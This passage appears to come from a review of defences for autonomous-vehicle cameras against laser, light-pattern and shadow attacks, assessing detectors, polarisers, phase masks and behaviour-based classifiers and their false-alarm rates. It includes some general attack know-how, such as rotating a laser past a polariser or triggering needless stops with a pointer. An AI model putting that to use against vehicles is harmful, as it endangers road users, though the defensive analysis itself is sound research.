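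A map could help because it would show a stop sign at that junction whatever the camera recorded. Systems that combine maps with camera images already exist, although roadworks signs and recent changes would make the two disagree even without an attack. Digital signalling units, which send information to cars electronically, could provide another check, but Kühr and colleagues found that researchers had barely explored the units' possible security benefit.

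### Detecting implausible light

Laser light often looks out of place, with a saturated colour, a hard edge or a straight streak across the frame. In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) built a detector that looks for both laser beams and laser spots in real time. They first simplified the attacks to use a fixed light pattern that needs no tuning for each scene. The simplified attacks still worsened object recognition and disrupted the fusion of camera and lidar data.

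Basic image filters and colour analysis could find the more obvious patterns. Subtler ones required checks on their shape, so the detector combines statistical and geometric features. It was more than 90 percent accurate on a compact computer. The published examples are ordinary images with the same bright streaks or green circles added, which suggests that the team simulated the light. A fixed pattern is also easier to learn than a varied one, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who changes the colour or shape.

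*Laser Guard* (2025) checks images for implausible contrast and variance. It filtered out 70 to 75 percent of attacked street signs and 80 percent of other attacked objects. The check took about 24 milliseconds for spots and 57 for beams. At 30 frames a second, the beam check would fall behind unless it skipped frames or processed several at once.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Laser Shield*, instead put a polariser in the light's path. Many lasers emit polarised light, whose waves vibrate in one direction, and a polariser passes the share

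$$\frac{I}{I_0}=\cos^2\theta$$

where θ is the angle between that direction and the filter's axis. At 90 degrees it blocks the beam, and at 80 degrees it passes 3 percent. At 0 degrees it passes everything, so an attacker could defeat a fixed polariser by rotating the laser. A polariser also blocks about half of ordinary daylight, which is a serious loss at night, and can't single out light from a flashlight or LED, which is mostly unpolarised.

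None of these methods would detect a shadow, and a patch of reflected sunlight might look natural enough to go undetected. Brake lights, neon signs and emergency lights could trigger false alarms.

### Restoring dazzled images

Software can't recover detail from saturated pixels, so Peng, Fleet and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to See Through Dazzle*, changed the optics as well. An ordinary lens would focus the laser in their study on a spot about four pixels wide. They placed a phase mask, a transparent element that bends light in a chosen pattern, next to the lens to spread the spot over hundreds of pixels. The brightest point then receives far less light. Leaving out noise, the sensor records

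$$s=\min\{s_{\max},\;h*(b+\ell)\}$$

where *b* is the scene, ℓ is the laser and *h* is the pattern into which the mask spreads each point of light. The asterisk means that the mask does this to every point, so it blurs the scene too. Because the team knows *h*, a neural network can undo most of the blur. It also fills in any areas that are still saturated.

In simulation, the system coped with a laser a million times as strong as the level that saturates the sensor, about the strength at which damage can begin. The laboratory test reached 10,000 times the saturation level, but it used a single scene, photographed with and without the laser. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original, the most advanced network scored 0.87 in simulation and 0.64 in the laboratory. A simpler version scored 0.80 in both. The researchers attribute the advanced network's lower laboratory score to reflections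 inside the lens, which left ghost patterns that their simulation had not included.

The mask protects the sensor instantly, but the software has to restore images as fast as the camera records them. It restored 25 frames a second at 256 by 256 pixels. The laboratory camera recorded 2,532 rows, so scaling its images down to that size would shrink a sign from 100 pixels tall to about 10.

*Learning to See Through Flare*, a 2025 follow-up by Peng, Gemar and colleagues, extended the method from one colour of light to the whole visible spectrum. The team designed the optical element and the restoration network together, trained them on 100,000 images and included lens flare in the simulation. Image quality was 10.1 percent better than with the earlier mask. The paper gives two different figures for the improvement in laser suppression, 5 times and 100 times. All the results come from simulation.

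This approach suits lasers aimed into the lens, but it doesn't help against a pattern on a sign, where no point is bright enough to need spreading. The network also fills gaps with what is likely to be there, so it could show empty road where there is a pedestrian. Both studies scored images by how closely they matched the originals, which doesn't show whether a car would detect the right objects in them.

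### Watching how the vehicle behaves

Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to detect attacks from the car's behaviour. They drove a small test vehicle while a real laser blinded its depth camera, and recorded 88,976 samples of the vehicle's state, about half of them during attacks. The best of seven classifiers, a random forest, classified 83.8 percent of samples correctly and detected 89.4 percent of the attacked ones. Its precision was 0.801, so about one alarm in five was false. These figures imply that it raised an alarm on about 22 percent of normal samples.

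The team also reports a threshold at which the classifier missed no attacks and raised false alarms on 3.98 percent of normal samples. This result is hard to reconcile with the main one, and it comes from a single test group of 3,893 normal and 13,902 attacked samples, although the team says it balanced the two classes in every group. The 22 percent figure is therefore safer to rely on.

In theory, this method can detect any attack that makes a car drive abnormally, including new ones. The experiment didn't test that, because the team trained the classifiers on examples of the same laser attack. Many dangerous errors also look like normal driving. For example, a car can make an ordinary stop for a phantom stop sign, or keep driving because it has missed a pedestrian. Even when the movement does look wrong, the method detects the attack only after the car has reacted to it.

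After an alarm, the proposed system switches to a backup module. In experiments with altered software, it restored trusted settings 0.002 seconds after detecting an attack. However, a backup that uses the same dazzled camera would perform no better.

### What research on weather, glare and flicker offers

Engineers have worked for decades on cameras that cope with rain, low sun and flickering lamps. Kühr and colleagues compared 35 studies of this problem with 42 security papers and found considerable overlap. Only four of the security papers dealt solely with defence, and none of these addressed the physical scene or the sensor.

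Flicker-mitigating sensors might weaken striped-light attacks, and HDR cameras handle a steady beam better. Passing the raw image through several image signal processors can also weaken a perturbation, because a pattern that survives one processor may not survive another. Tuning the processor for object detection instead of attractive pictures can improve detection too. Changing the processor may require only new software, while changing the sensor usually requires new hardware.

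Most of these links are proposals, and Kühr and colleagues tested only HDR against an attack. They also warn that an improvement made for ordinary conditions can create a weakness. The FLASH attack exploits one such weakness in HDR merging.

Training on simulated fog, noise and glare can make a network more reliable in all of them, and it doesn't rely on detecting a particular trace of an attack. But an attacker can search for the worst disturbance, whereas natural ones occur at random. If 2 percent of glare patterns still fool the trained network, an attacker who tries 200 random patterns on a copy of it has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one that works. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, a 2024 overview, credits adversarial training, which uses examples of attacks, with much better protection against known attacks and a small loss in normal performance.

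### False alarms over an hour of driving

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a paper can be too high for use in a car. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour. The table shows what different rates would mean if a system checked every frame.

| Check | False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.1% | 108 |
| Depth comparison | 1% | 1,080 |
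| Vehicle behaviour, chosen threshold | 3.98% | About 4,300 |
| Vehicle behaviour, main result | About 22% | About 23,400 |

A detector can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. If half the test images are clean, a detector with 90 percent accuracy could raise false alarms on 0 to 20 percent of the clean ones. If half its errors are false alarms, the rate is 10 percent, or 10,800 false alarms an hour.

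The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row, but this works poorly when errors come in bursts, as real errors do. With a 1 percent rate and independent errors, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in nine hours. The delay is only a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. If low sun or a wet road causes the same 1,080 false alarms in 18 bursts of two seconds each, the three-frame rule removes none of the bursts.

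One false alarm every nine hours may be too many if the car brakes each time. A car that meets a real attack once in 10,000 hours would brake for no reason more than 1,000 times for each attack. Switching to another sensor, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, is a much safer response to an uncertain alarm.

To be 95 percent confident that a system raises less than one false alarm an hour, researchers would need to test it on about 324,000 independent clean frames without a false alarm. That is three hours of video at 30 frames a second, but far more would be needed in practice because neighbouring frames are so alike. At the same frame rate, the 1,000 KITTI samples amount to 33 seconds.

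### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks used to test depth comparison and vehicle behaviour did not adapt to the detector, but an attacker who knows how a defence works can try to avoid it. For example, the attacker could keep the bright spot below 15 percent of the picture to avoid the depth comparison, or hold a pattern steady for longer than the vote lasts to avoid a voting system.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) warns that simple adaptive attacks usually defeat defences built into a model, and describes a harder test. The researchers added a second network that checks lidar data from another viewpoint. They then assumed that the attacker knew the design and searched for false points that would fool both networks at once, but without success. A similar test for cameras would involve computing a light pattern to fool the object detector and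 the alarm together, then projecting it onto a real scene.

An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. If the car stops whenever it detects a laser, a cheap laser pointer is enough to stop it.
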